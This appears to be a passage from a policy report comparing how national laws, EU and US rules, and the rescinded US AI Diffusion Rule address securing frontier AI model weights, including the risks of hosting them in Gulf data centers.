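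| UK bill, as introduced | Data center operators | Usually one megawatt | No | Proportionate to the risk | Regulator can inspect | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies that affect the Korean market | 10²⁶ operations for safety duties | No | General risk management | Ministry can investigate | 30 million won |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Companies that develop or use AI | General | No | None stated | Government can investigate and advise | None |
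| China's cybersecurity law | Network operators | Operating a network in China | No | Depends on the network's importance | Regulators can inspect | 10 million yuan in the worst cases |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Major cloud and data center providers | Government designation | No | General cybersecurity codes | Regulator can demand information | Fines |
| India's 2022 cyber directions | Data centers and other companies | A cyber incident | No | Six-hour reporting, not a security level | Government can demand information | A fine or up to a year in prison |
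| Saudi and UAE cybersecurity rules | Mainly critical organisations | Government designation | No | General controls | National authorities | Varies |

### Duties that follow the market and duties that follow the site

The EU's duty depends on whether a model is on the EU market, regardless of where its weights are stored. If the French developer moved its weights from Frankfurt to Nairobi, Article 55 would still require adequate protection. The developer could escape the duty only by keeping the model off the EU market, which would mean losing its European customers.

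American state laws also depend little on where the weights are. SB 53 defines the developers it covers by their computing power and revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A developer could move all its servers to Texas and still have duties under that law if New Yorkers used the model.

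The rules that apply to a data center usually depend on where it is located. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents applies to an operator in Mumbai, but a developer can avoid it by storing its copy of the weights in another country. Developers can avoid building inspections in the United Kingdom or network rules in China the same way. Unless a developer needs a local site, it may respond to a strict rule by moving the copy to a nearby country.

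A market rule is hard to escape but hard to check, because the AI Office can demand documents about a Kenyan data center but can't send inspectors there without Kenya's cooperation. Kenya can inspect the building whenever its law allows, but once the developer removes the weights, it loses authority over them. A good arrangement would therefore combine an EU duty that covers the Kenyan copy with local inspectors who can confirm that the guards are there.

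The legal duty may also fall on a company that doesn't control the building. Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds the French developer, not its Singaporean landlord. Their contract would need to require the landlord to secure the weights, allow the developer to inspect, and report any breach quickly. If the landlord breaks that contract, the EU can still hold the developer responsible.

Penalties need to be large enough to make moving or cheating unattractive. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. By the Carnegie estimate, opening a 100-megawatt site three months sooner is worth $178 million. If a developer could save those three months by skipping a security measure, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of receiving that fine was roughly even or better. A $1 million penalty in California equals the money lost to about half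 a day of delay at the same site.

A violation can lead to fines, and the Commission can also require corrective measures. Bad publicity could drive away customers who care about security. All of these consequences depend on someone discovering the violation.

### Where governments have retreated

The EU relaxed its AI Act in 2026, but mostly in another area. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment's recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The Commission's original proposal, *Digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens* (2025) in its Danish version, also cited competitiveness and lighter administrative burdens.

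Lawfare noted before the law's adoption that the delay didn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Article 55, which specifically requires developers to protect frontier models, kept its August 2026 enforcement date. The delay did give some companies more time to improve their defences, because the postponed rules include general cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, including protection against attacks on a model's confidentiality.

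California considered a much stronger duty before SB 53. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable steps to protect large models, including against "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually means skilled attackers working for states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, and warning against holding back innovation. The veto stopped a stronger standard from taking effect without weakening any existing protection for weights.

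President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report who possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and an order three days later described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Biden's reporting rule didn't set a minimum level of security, but it would have given the government evidence about commercial security that outsiders still lack.

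The United States withdrew a second measure that was more closely tied to the competition for investment. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to make land available for AI data centers, with security requirements that included protecting model weights stored there. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 in an order meant to speed up data center construction. On the same day, his administration published the AI Action Plan, which calls for high-security sites for military and intelligence use.

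The July order, which aimed to speed up construction, revoked a framework that included weight security. Security may not have been the part the government wanted to remove, because Biden's order also contained requirements on clean energy and labour. The revocation probably didn't weaken protection at any working site, because six months was too short to build a large data center under the original terms. Agencies can still put security conditions in a lease, but Biden's order no longer requires them to.

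## How American export rules set, and then dropped, conditions for weights abroad

Rules for federal land protect weights only inside the United States. To protect copies in other countries, the government can use export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In January 2025, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let companies keep the most advanced closed weights abroad without applying for a licence only if the building holding them met a security standard. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

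### Which weights needed a licence

US export law sorts sensitive goods, software and technology into classes, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The AI Diffusion Rule created a class, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about the threshold that California and New York later used in their own laws.

The class didn't cover published weights, so developers could still post their weights online for anyone to download. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, describes another exemption, for closed models that took fewer operations to train than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was over the basic threshold. Developers could work this out themselves or ask BIS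 to confirm it.

The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption, but it compares what the models can do, while the American rule compared the computing used to train them. Computing is easier to measure, but a developer with unusually efficient methods could build a model better than any open one with less computing than the open model required. Whether BIS would have controlled that model depended on whose methods it assumed when estimating the computing needed.

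Under US export law, showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries. Because American developers employ many foreign engineers, the exemption probably spared them a great deal of disruption. It also left the vetting of those employees mostly to the developers.

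### Weights trained abroad on American chips

The rule also covered weights trained in another country if the data center used advanced chips subject to US export controls. Legally, the data center counted as a plant and the weights as its product. Fine-tuning the model or compressing the file did not release the weights from control.

If the French developer had trained its model in France on American chips, it would therefore have needed to follow the American rule before sending a copy to Kenya. The United States would have had a legal claim over the file itself, as well as the power to withhold future chip shipments. Few frontier developers could have avoided this, because most of the advanced AI chips they use come from American companies.

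### Where the weights could go

Exporting weights in class 4E091 to any destination required a licence. Whether a company could get a licence, or do without one, depended on how the rules sorted countries into three groups. The most trusted group was the United States and 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries formed the middle group.

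For weights, the rule looked at where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, as well as where the building stood.

| Company receiving the weights | Location of the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Based in the United States or a partner country | Anywhere abroad except Macau and the embargoed countries | No licence application if the building met the security conditions |
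| Based in any other country | Anywhere abroad | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |
| Any company | Macau or an embargoed country | Licence needed, with no exemption for secure buildings |

The first row describes a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Read literally, it required a secure building both in partner countries, such as Germany, and in other countries, such as Kenya. Separate guidelines for approved data center operators imposed the same conditions only outside the partner countries. Neither the exception nor the guidelines applied to copies of the weights that stayed in the United States, because they had not been exported.

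The French developer could have used this exception in Kenya, but its Singaporean landlord could not, because Singapore wasn't a partner. So the developer would have had to keep the landlord's staff from getting the weights, perhaps with confidential computing. Since Poland wasn't a partner either, a developer based there would probably have been refused, however well it protected its copy.

The exception would have made it harder for host countries to compete by lowering their standards. Kenya could have required less security, but the French developer would still have needed a building that met the American conditions. In the earlier example of two competing hosts, an outside condition on both could have kept their standards strict without any agreement between them.

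### What a secure building needed

Three paragraphs of the export regulations, numbered 14, 15 and 18 in supplement no. 10 to part 748, set the security conditions.

Paragraph 14 covered the building and its general security. The data center had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's scheme for approving commercial cloud services. Those requirements come from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 standard also builds on. BIS added nine controls from the catalogue, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which specialists try to get into the facility. Operators had to put weights in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

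The server area could not have windows. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system, with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering. The paragraph didn't explain how a private company would stop the host country's police from seizing its chips.

An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the NIST requirements every year and make the result available to BIS. That was a stronger outside check than the one in the EU's Code.

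Paragraph 15 required operators to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave even indirect access to the weights, operators had to work out the rate of output legitimate users needed, then monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less at that rate, operators had to restrict the interface to a few well-defined functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning, and review it thoroughly.

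Transferring a one-terabyte file over six months takes about 507 kilobits per second. A research interface capped at 400 kilobits per second would have avoided the extra restriction. The busy public site described earlier, which needed 32 megabits per second for its answers, would have needed a narrow interface but could have kept that speed.

This was a reasonable compromise between the RAND experts who liked output limits and those who thought they would cripple a commercial service. But a thief who got past the narrow interface at the public site could still have taken the whole file within days. The paragraph also didn't require hardware to enforce the cap, or specify whether to count the full file or a compressed one. If the thief compressed the file to 250 gigabytes, the rate needed to steal it in six months would fall to about 127 kilobits per second.

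Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and a program for detecting insider threats. The operator had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries had to be checked more closely.

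The rule had no similar exclusion for people who had worked for the host country's government. In Kenya, for example, a former Chinese intelligence officer could not have worked alone near the servers, but a former Kenyan one could. The rule was designed mainly to keep weights from China and other embargoed countries, and much less to stop the host itself from taking them.

Together, the paragraphs roughly match SL3, with an output limit that resembles part of SL4. None mentions confidential computing or shielding.

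### The Validated End User programme

Under its Validated End User programme, BIS reviews a recipient once, and exporters can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS extended the programme to data centers in autumn 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split the data center version into two kinds of approval.

Only operators based in the United States or a partner country could get a "universal" approval, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A "national" approval was also open to operators from most other countries, but it covered only one country at a time and could depend on assurances from that country's government.

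In their applications, operators described their ties to the governments and militaries of embargoed countries and how they would keep Chinese equipment out of their supply chain. National applicants also normally listed their current and potential customers and explained how they would confirm that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how quickly the machines responded to signals from nearby servers.

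Both kinds of operator had to certify that they would meet the requirements in the three security paragraphs by 15 January 2026. They also had to prevent influence by owners from embargoed countries, secure their chips in transit, report to BIS twice a year and allow inspections of their records. BIS could withdraw the approval if they broke the terms.

In return, approved operators could get many more chips. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a press estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On that basis, an operator with national approval could have installed about 316,000 H100s in one country by 2027, while buyers in an ordinary country who needed individual licences would have shared about 49,000. A host country that wanted a large data center therefore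 had a strong reason to help an operator pass the security review.

Universal operators could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and its partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Approval for chips did not automatically allow an operator to hold frontier weights. Outside the partner countries, a company based in the United States or a partner country had to own or operate the facility that stored them. Operators also needed permission to train a model in class 4E091 there, though they could fine-tune one with up to a quarter of the computing used in its original training. These restrictions did not apply to selling access to a finished model, so a Kenyan bank could have used a frontier American model through a service, though no Kenyan company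 was likely to get permission to hold its weights.

### Whether anyone had to comply

The rule took effect on 15 January 2025, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

BIS announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The announcement came three days before the first deadline and eight months before companies had to meet the security conditions.

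The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so the security conditions formally became due in January 2026 and remained for about ten months. The November 2026 rule, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes the old rule as one that "has never been enforced". The conditions therefore never bound anyone in practice, though some cloud companies may have met much of paragraph 14 anyway to sell to the US government.

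The long delay also made it harder to know what the law required. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about parts of the rule that had repeated or strengthened earlier guidance. A company planning a foreign data center had to decide how much to spend on meeting conditions that were still in the regulations but that BIS had promised to remove.

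Dropping the rule probably did not reduce security at any existing site, because no site had to comply yet. But it removed a planned security minimum for new sites, including those in countries with no rule of their own for securing weights.

### Arguments over the 2025 rule

BIS defended the rule as necessary for national security and said it would help advanced AI spread within secure ecosystems. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, says the rule's main aim was to prevent misuse of American AI in weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. BIS also argued that a three-year plan for chip exports would make things more predictable for industry.

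Chipmakers and many foreign governments objected to the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD expected the restrictions to push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule sent a message to 120 countries that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission complained that the rule treated many countries as second-tier and said EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

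The Commerce Department largely accepted these arguments. It said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) also describes pushback from allies and the American AI industry over competitiveness.

These are good objections to chip quotas and country groups, but weaker ones to guards, staff vetting and output limits, which none of the critics singled out. The warning about Chinese suppliers is also more persuasive for chips than for weights, because customers in most countries could still have used American models through a service. BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept the security conditions, perhaps with a cheaper alternative to FedRAMP High for smaller operators.

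The country groups were a weakness in the control on weights. The rule treated the location of a company's headquarters as more important than its security, so a Polish or Singaporean company with excellent protection would have had little chance of a licence. If BIS had let any company outside the embargoed countries qualify by meeting the security conditions, more companies would have had a reason to improve their security.

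When the United States ended the rule, it was competing as a supplier and worried that overly strict terms would lose it customers and goodwill. Its stated reasons didn't include competition between host countries. The effect on weights could still be similar to that of a race between hosts, since in both cases a government gives up a security requirement to avoid losing business to a rival.

### The June 2026 letters

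In June 2026, the US government sent letters that required licences for two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A government can act much faster by letter than by writing a general rule. BIS, for example, can tell an individual company that it needs a licence to export specified items to certain people or places.

A licence requirement of this kind controls who may receive or use a model, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's exception set how well a company had to protect the weights. Suppose a government lets a Japanese bank use a model through a service but forbids a Brazilian bank from doing so. The weights may stay in the same building in Virginia under the same security either way, and a thief who copies them can share them with either bank or anyone else.

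Better security does not stop a paying customer from misusing or distilling the model, but controls on users might slow this down. A government worried about both theft and misuse would need both kinds of rule.

Export controls can also help secure weights. If a foreign company wants the weights themselves, refusing it a licence means one fewer copy to protect. A developer that can't serve customers in a region has less reason to put copies there. A government can also attach security conditions when it grants a licence.

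However, letters to one company that name Mythos and Fable do not cover a rival's model, even if theft of that model would be just as dangerous. ECCN 4E091 would have covered every closed model over its threshold, unless the exemption for models behind open ones applied.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule mainly addresses the practice of companies based in China renting time on the most advanced American chips in data centers elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this practice to earlier restrictions, which barred these companies from buying the chips but appeared to let them rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips, and data centers grew up there to serve Chinese customers.

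This is some evidence that differences between countries' rules can move AI investment. But these customers could not lawfully buy the same chips at home, which is a much stronger reason to go abroad than the cost of better security.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count together toward this limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence by treating it as a small order.

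The exporter must find out whom the data center serves, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already installed (National Law Review, 2026). An operator that later starts providing restricted computing must get permission, and one that was already doing so before the rule came out has 90 days to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

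The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk that they will reach prohibited users. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries already needed such a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent don't need a licence if the supplier sends monthly reports.

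The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, the control on weights trained abroad, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception and the Validated End User programme for data centers. The general Validated End User programme remains, as do worldwide controls on some foreign-made chips. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions, but doesn't mention the removal of the weights control.

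BIS's policy on exports to China had already put more emphasis on who uses the chips. In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling certain chips there, including customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. These checks may keep a prohibited company from renting the chips, but they don't require a data center to encrypt the weights it holds or limit how fast those weights can be transferred out.

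The United States is prepared to pressure host governments over these customer checks. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States could pressure hosts in similar ways to protect weights, but the new rule targets evasion of the chip controls.

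Courts may have to decide whether BIS has the power to regulate remote computing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer authority. Congress has not passed the bill. A successful challenge to the remote-access controls would not necessarily bring back the control on weights, which BIS removed in a separate part of the rule.

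### What governs weights abroad now

Since November 2026, American export law has had no classification for advanced closed weights. The French developer can normally send its copy to Kenya without an American licence, even if it trained the model on American chips. The building's security depends on the developer's own policy, its contract with the landlord, Kenyan law and, if the model is on the EU market, the EU's requirement to protect it.

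Some general American controls still apply. Sending unpublished technology to an embargoed country, to a sanctioned company or for a prohibited military use can require a licence, even if the technology has no export classification of its own. According to Mondaq, a May 2025 BIS policy statement treats training models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries as a warning sign of possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also add requirements through letters to individual companies.

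The United States can also attach security conditions to chip licences, as it may do under its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but only where it requires a licence. Kenya is not in any of the country groups for which advanced chips require one, so an exporter could send chips there without a licence unless the buyer or the data center's customers triggered another control.

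The exemption for American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has a similar effect. American cloud companies are probably among the most likely to hold American frontier weights in those countries, but their chips don't routinely need a licence to which BIS could attach a security condition. BIS gets monthly reports on what was shipped and to whom, but these don't cover how well anyone is protecting the weights.

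BIS is accepting comments on the interim rule until January 2027 and could revise it afterwards. The agency could restore a security condition for weights without restoring the chip quotas and country groups that drew most of the opposition in 2025.

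## Hosting weights abroad, and the agreements with the Gulf states

After the United States removed its control on weights in November 2026, the protection of most copies abroad depended on developers, host countries and the agreements between them. The largest agreements are for data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which can offer developers cheap energy, quick construction and state funding. The public terms mostly concern keeping American chips away from China, and very few deal with preventing weights from leaving the data centers.

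### What a foreign site adds to the risk

Thieves can attack a data center in any country, but at a foreign site the developer also has to consider what the host government might do and who might attack the host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the host's legal powers, dependence on the host, physical attack, theft and sabotage among the main risks. It is the first paper in a series, so it describes these risks without estimating them. Google's charitable arm funded the work.

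A host government can order the operator to hand over data or to change how it runs the site. The second kind of order could be worse for weights. If Kenyan police seize a server, the French developer will notice that it is missing. If they make the Singaporean operator install a monitoring device and keep it secret, the developer may never find out.

The government can also pressure the people who work there, for example by threatening a technician with arrest or cancelling a residence permit. Two-person approval is a weak defence against this if both people live in Nairobi, because the same police force can arrest them both. A developer can make such pressure less effective by having one of the two approve from another country.

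A government that controls the operator may not need an order to reach a customer's weights. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company leading the largest project in the Gulf. A contract with G42 therefore gives a developer less protection from the state than a contract with an independent operator would, though his control doesn't mean that he would use G42 to reach the weights.

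A developer's dependence on a foreign site builds up more slowly. The developer can delete its weights from the site in minutes, but it can't quickly replace the computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment figures given earlier, an American data center takes about two years to open, and a one-gigawatt site loses roughly $5.5 billion for each year of delay. A developer that had to replace a site of that size might therefore lose about $11 billion, on top of what it had spent on the old one, so it would be reluctant to leave over a dispute about guards.

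Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI data centers will become as concentrated. It also warns that the United States could end up making new security commitments to defend them.

### Laws that can compel access

The United States also has such powers, including those in the CLOUD Act. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) traces G42's efforts to build secure systems to that law, which the UAE and other countries thought weakened their control over their own data.

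Legislators mostly wrote these laws with messages and customer records in mind, so whether they reach weights depends on how broadly they define data.

| Host | Main power | Does it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warrants for data that service providers hold for customers, at home or abroad | Probably, if a customer stores them with a provider and they are evidence of a crime |
| United Kingdom | Warrants to interfere with equipment, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Yes, on its wording, which covers communications and "any other information" |
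| India | Orders to monitor or decrypt information in any computer, under the Information Technology Act 2000 | Yes, on its wording, for purposes such as national security |
| China | Duties to cooperate with security agencies, under laws of 2017 and 2021 | Yes, because data includes any electronic record of information |
| Kenya | Court orders to produce or seize stored data, under a 2018 cybercrime law | Probably, in a criminal investigation |

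Under the American law, a US warrant could probably reach the French developer's weights if it rented space from an American cloud company in Kenya, because the weights would be a customer's file. But an American developer that kept its weights on its own servers would not be holding them for a customer, so the law wouldn't cover them, although an ordinary search warrant or subpoena might still reach them. In either case, investigators would need a reason to think the weights were relevant to a crime, which would be unusual.

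These laws differ more in who approves an order than in what they can reach. British ministers need a judicial commissioner's approval for most equipment warrants, while a senior Indian official can issue a decryption order without a judge's approval. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, prosecutors can search premises and seize evidence, but much less is public about what the security services may do.

Encryption protects weights from a government order only if the person who receives the order can't decrypt them. British law can require a company to remove encryption that it applied itself. In India, someone in charge of a computer who refuses to help with decryption can go to prison for up to seven years. The United States has not settled whether companies must give this kind of help, because the FBI dropped its 2016 case against Apple over a locked iPhone after finding another way to unlock it.

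If the developer uses confidential computing and keeps the keys in France, the Kenyan landlord can hand over only encrypted data when ordered to produce the weights. Kenya would then have to demand the keys from the developer, which could refuse and lose the site. Where the keys and the people who can use them are located may therefore matter as much as the wording of the host country's law.

### Physical attack

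On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had begun in February. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

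Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted months after the attacks. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of a large G42 project, as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned in October that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

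An attack that destroys a copy of the weights doesn't give that copy to the attacker, and the developer will have others. Theft becomes a risk afterwards, when the cameras and alarms have failed and firefighters, engineers and soldiers are walking through the building. Someone could take a drive from the debris without anyone missing it. Encryption would protect the weights on that drive, and weights in a chip's working memory disappear when the power goes off.

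The UAE's response to the strikes could also affect the risk of theft. Four of Reuters' sources said the planned campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other ideas under discussion, including missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data.

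Spreading the campus out prevents one missile from destroying everything, but it leaves more buildings to guard. By the earlier arithmetic, if each of ten sites has a 1% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. Underground sites might offset some of this risk because they are harder to break into. The National notes that each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, which will also raise costs.

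### The work at the site and who runs it

Brookings considers the risks greatest at sites that develop frontier models, either by training them or by running them for research, and lower at sites that only serve customers.

| Work at the site | What a thief could take | What the host or an attacker could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The newest weights, plus training code and data | The developer's next model |
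| Research on unreleased models | The newest weights and experimental results | The developer's research |
| Serving a released closed model | Weights that are valuable for months | Service to customers in the region |
| Running open models | No secret weights | Service to customers in the region |

Egan recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training for themselves and offer other partners computing power below the frontier. The Gulf states would then hold mostly open models and copies of models for serving customers. But the same chips can often both train and serve models, so a site that starts by serving customers could later train models. An agreement that relied on the distinction between training and serving would need a way to check how the chips were used.

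The operator matters because it chooses the staff and holds the administrator accounts. An American cloud company that owns its building in the UAE can use its own technicians and procedures, and American authorities can give orders to its directors. A developer that rents from G42 relies much more on its contract. In either case, the UAE's police can enter the building.

Stargate UAE falls somewhere between these arrangements. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. This should give OpenAI more control over its software than an ordinary tenant has, but the building belongs to G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls.

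### Data embassies

A host country can try to reassure foreign operators by giving up some of its legal authority over a site. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data center under the legal control of a party other than the host country, usually a foreign state. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017 so that Estonia could keep copies of government data abroad.

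Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would extend the idea to businesses and create three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use. An extended hub would have a separate operator but still depend on an agreement with the foreign government. In a virtual hub, a Saudi service provider could host a customer's data under the law of a chosen foreign country.

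The draft law is meant to attract investment. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) says it aims to bring in foreign governments and companies to develop and host AI infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and people in the industry also expected it to help Saudi Arabia obtain American chips that export controls had blocked.

Such a law could remove one of the main risks of hosting weights abroad. Bird & Bird's *KSA* says that foreign governments and technology companies would know that the law of the country of origin applied to their data. If Saudi Arabia kept to this, its courts could not use an ordinary order to obtain the French developer's weights. The developer would still depend on Saudi electricity, police and air defences, and the arrangement could not physically stop Saudi forces from entering the site.

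The exemption could also leave nobody to check security, because Saudi inspectors might have no authority inside the hub and French inspectors might never travel there. The draft could therefore raise or lower protection, depending on the foreign law and who enforces it. The weights would be better protected if the host gave up its power to seize them but kept its power to inspect the guards than if it gave up both.

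The draft does not seem to have become law. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a June blog post from Across Africa News, described it as still under review more than a year after the public consultation closed. The post is a weak source, but it is more recent than most of the legal commentary on the draft.

Saudi Arabia has a special economic zone for cloud computing. The zone's rules were due to take effect on 16 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones*. Companies in the zone are exempt from ordinary company and registration law, but not from Saudi law as a whole. The exemptions make it easier to set up a business but don't remove the state's power to demand data.

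Other countries have made similar offers. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centers stay under the law of the customers' home country. The law does not protect against physical attacks, such as the drone strike on Amazon's data center there. India's government said in its 2023 budget that it would allow data embassies in a financial zone in Gujarat.

Saudi Arabia is also considering a rule that would increase its authority over personal data by making companies store it inside the kingdom, according to National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes*. The proposal doesn't cover weights, but a developer that had to store its users' data there might decide to serve those users from there too, which would put another copy of the weights in the kingdom.

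### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The Gulf agreements started with American concern about China. G42 had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, and members of Congress questioned its investments and other dealings in China. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023. The following year, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to replace Chinese technology with American technology, Silicon UK reported. The Biden administration also granted licences for the company to buy Nvidia chips.

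Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May 2024 that a later phase of the company's deal with G42 could involve sending model weights to the UAE. There was not yet a good way to keep weights encrypted during use, so Microsoft was considering a separately locked area inside the data center for the chips and weights. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 had to provide such an area.

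According to the record of this deal, G42 raised its security, at least against China, to get American chips and a valuable partner.

### The May 2025 agreements and the chip licences

President Trump announced much larger agreements during a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Egan describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included more than $80 billion in AI investments between American and Saudi companies. Nvidia said it would send a first shipment of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned company, which planned to install several hundred thousand over five years.

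The governments announced the size of these projects before they had agreed how to protect them. Egan noted in July 2025 that the security measures were "still being developed". According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Cutting those ties makes it harder for chips and weights to reach Chinese companies, but the investment does not directly improve security.

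The first licences under the UAE agreement went only to American companies such as Oracle. Semafor reported in October 2025 that the UAE had promised reciprocal investment, while G42 was still waiting for its own chips. In November, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. The department said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but didn't explain them in its announcement.

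The investment terms are clearer. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent licences required the UAE to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The first gigawatt of the campus will cost about $30 billion, so on those terms it would require another $30 billion of investment in the United States. The article says this would double the price of the chips for other countries, but that is an exaggeration, because the buyer would own its American investments and could earn a return on them.

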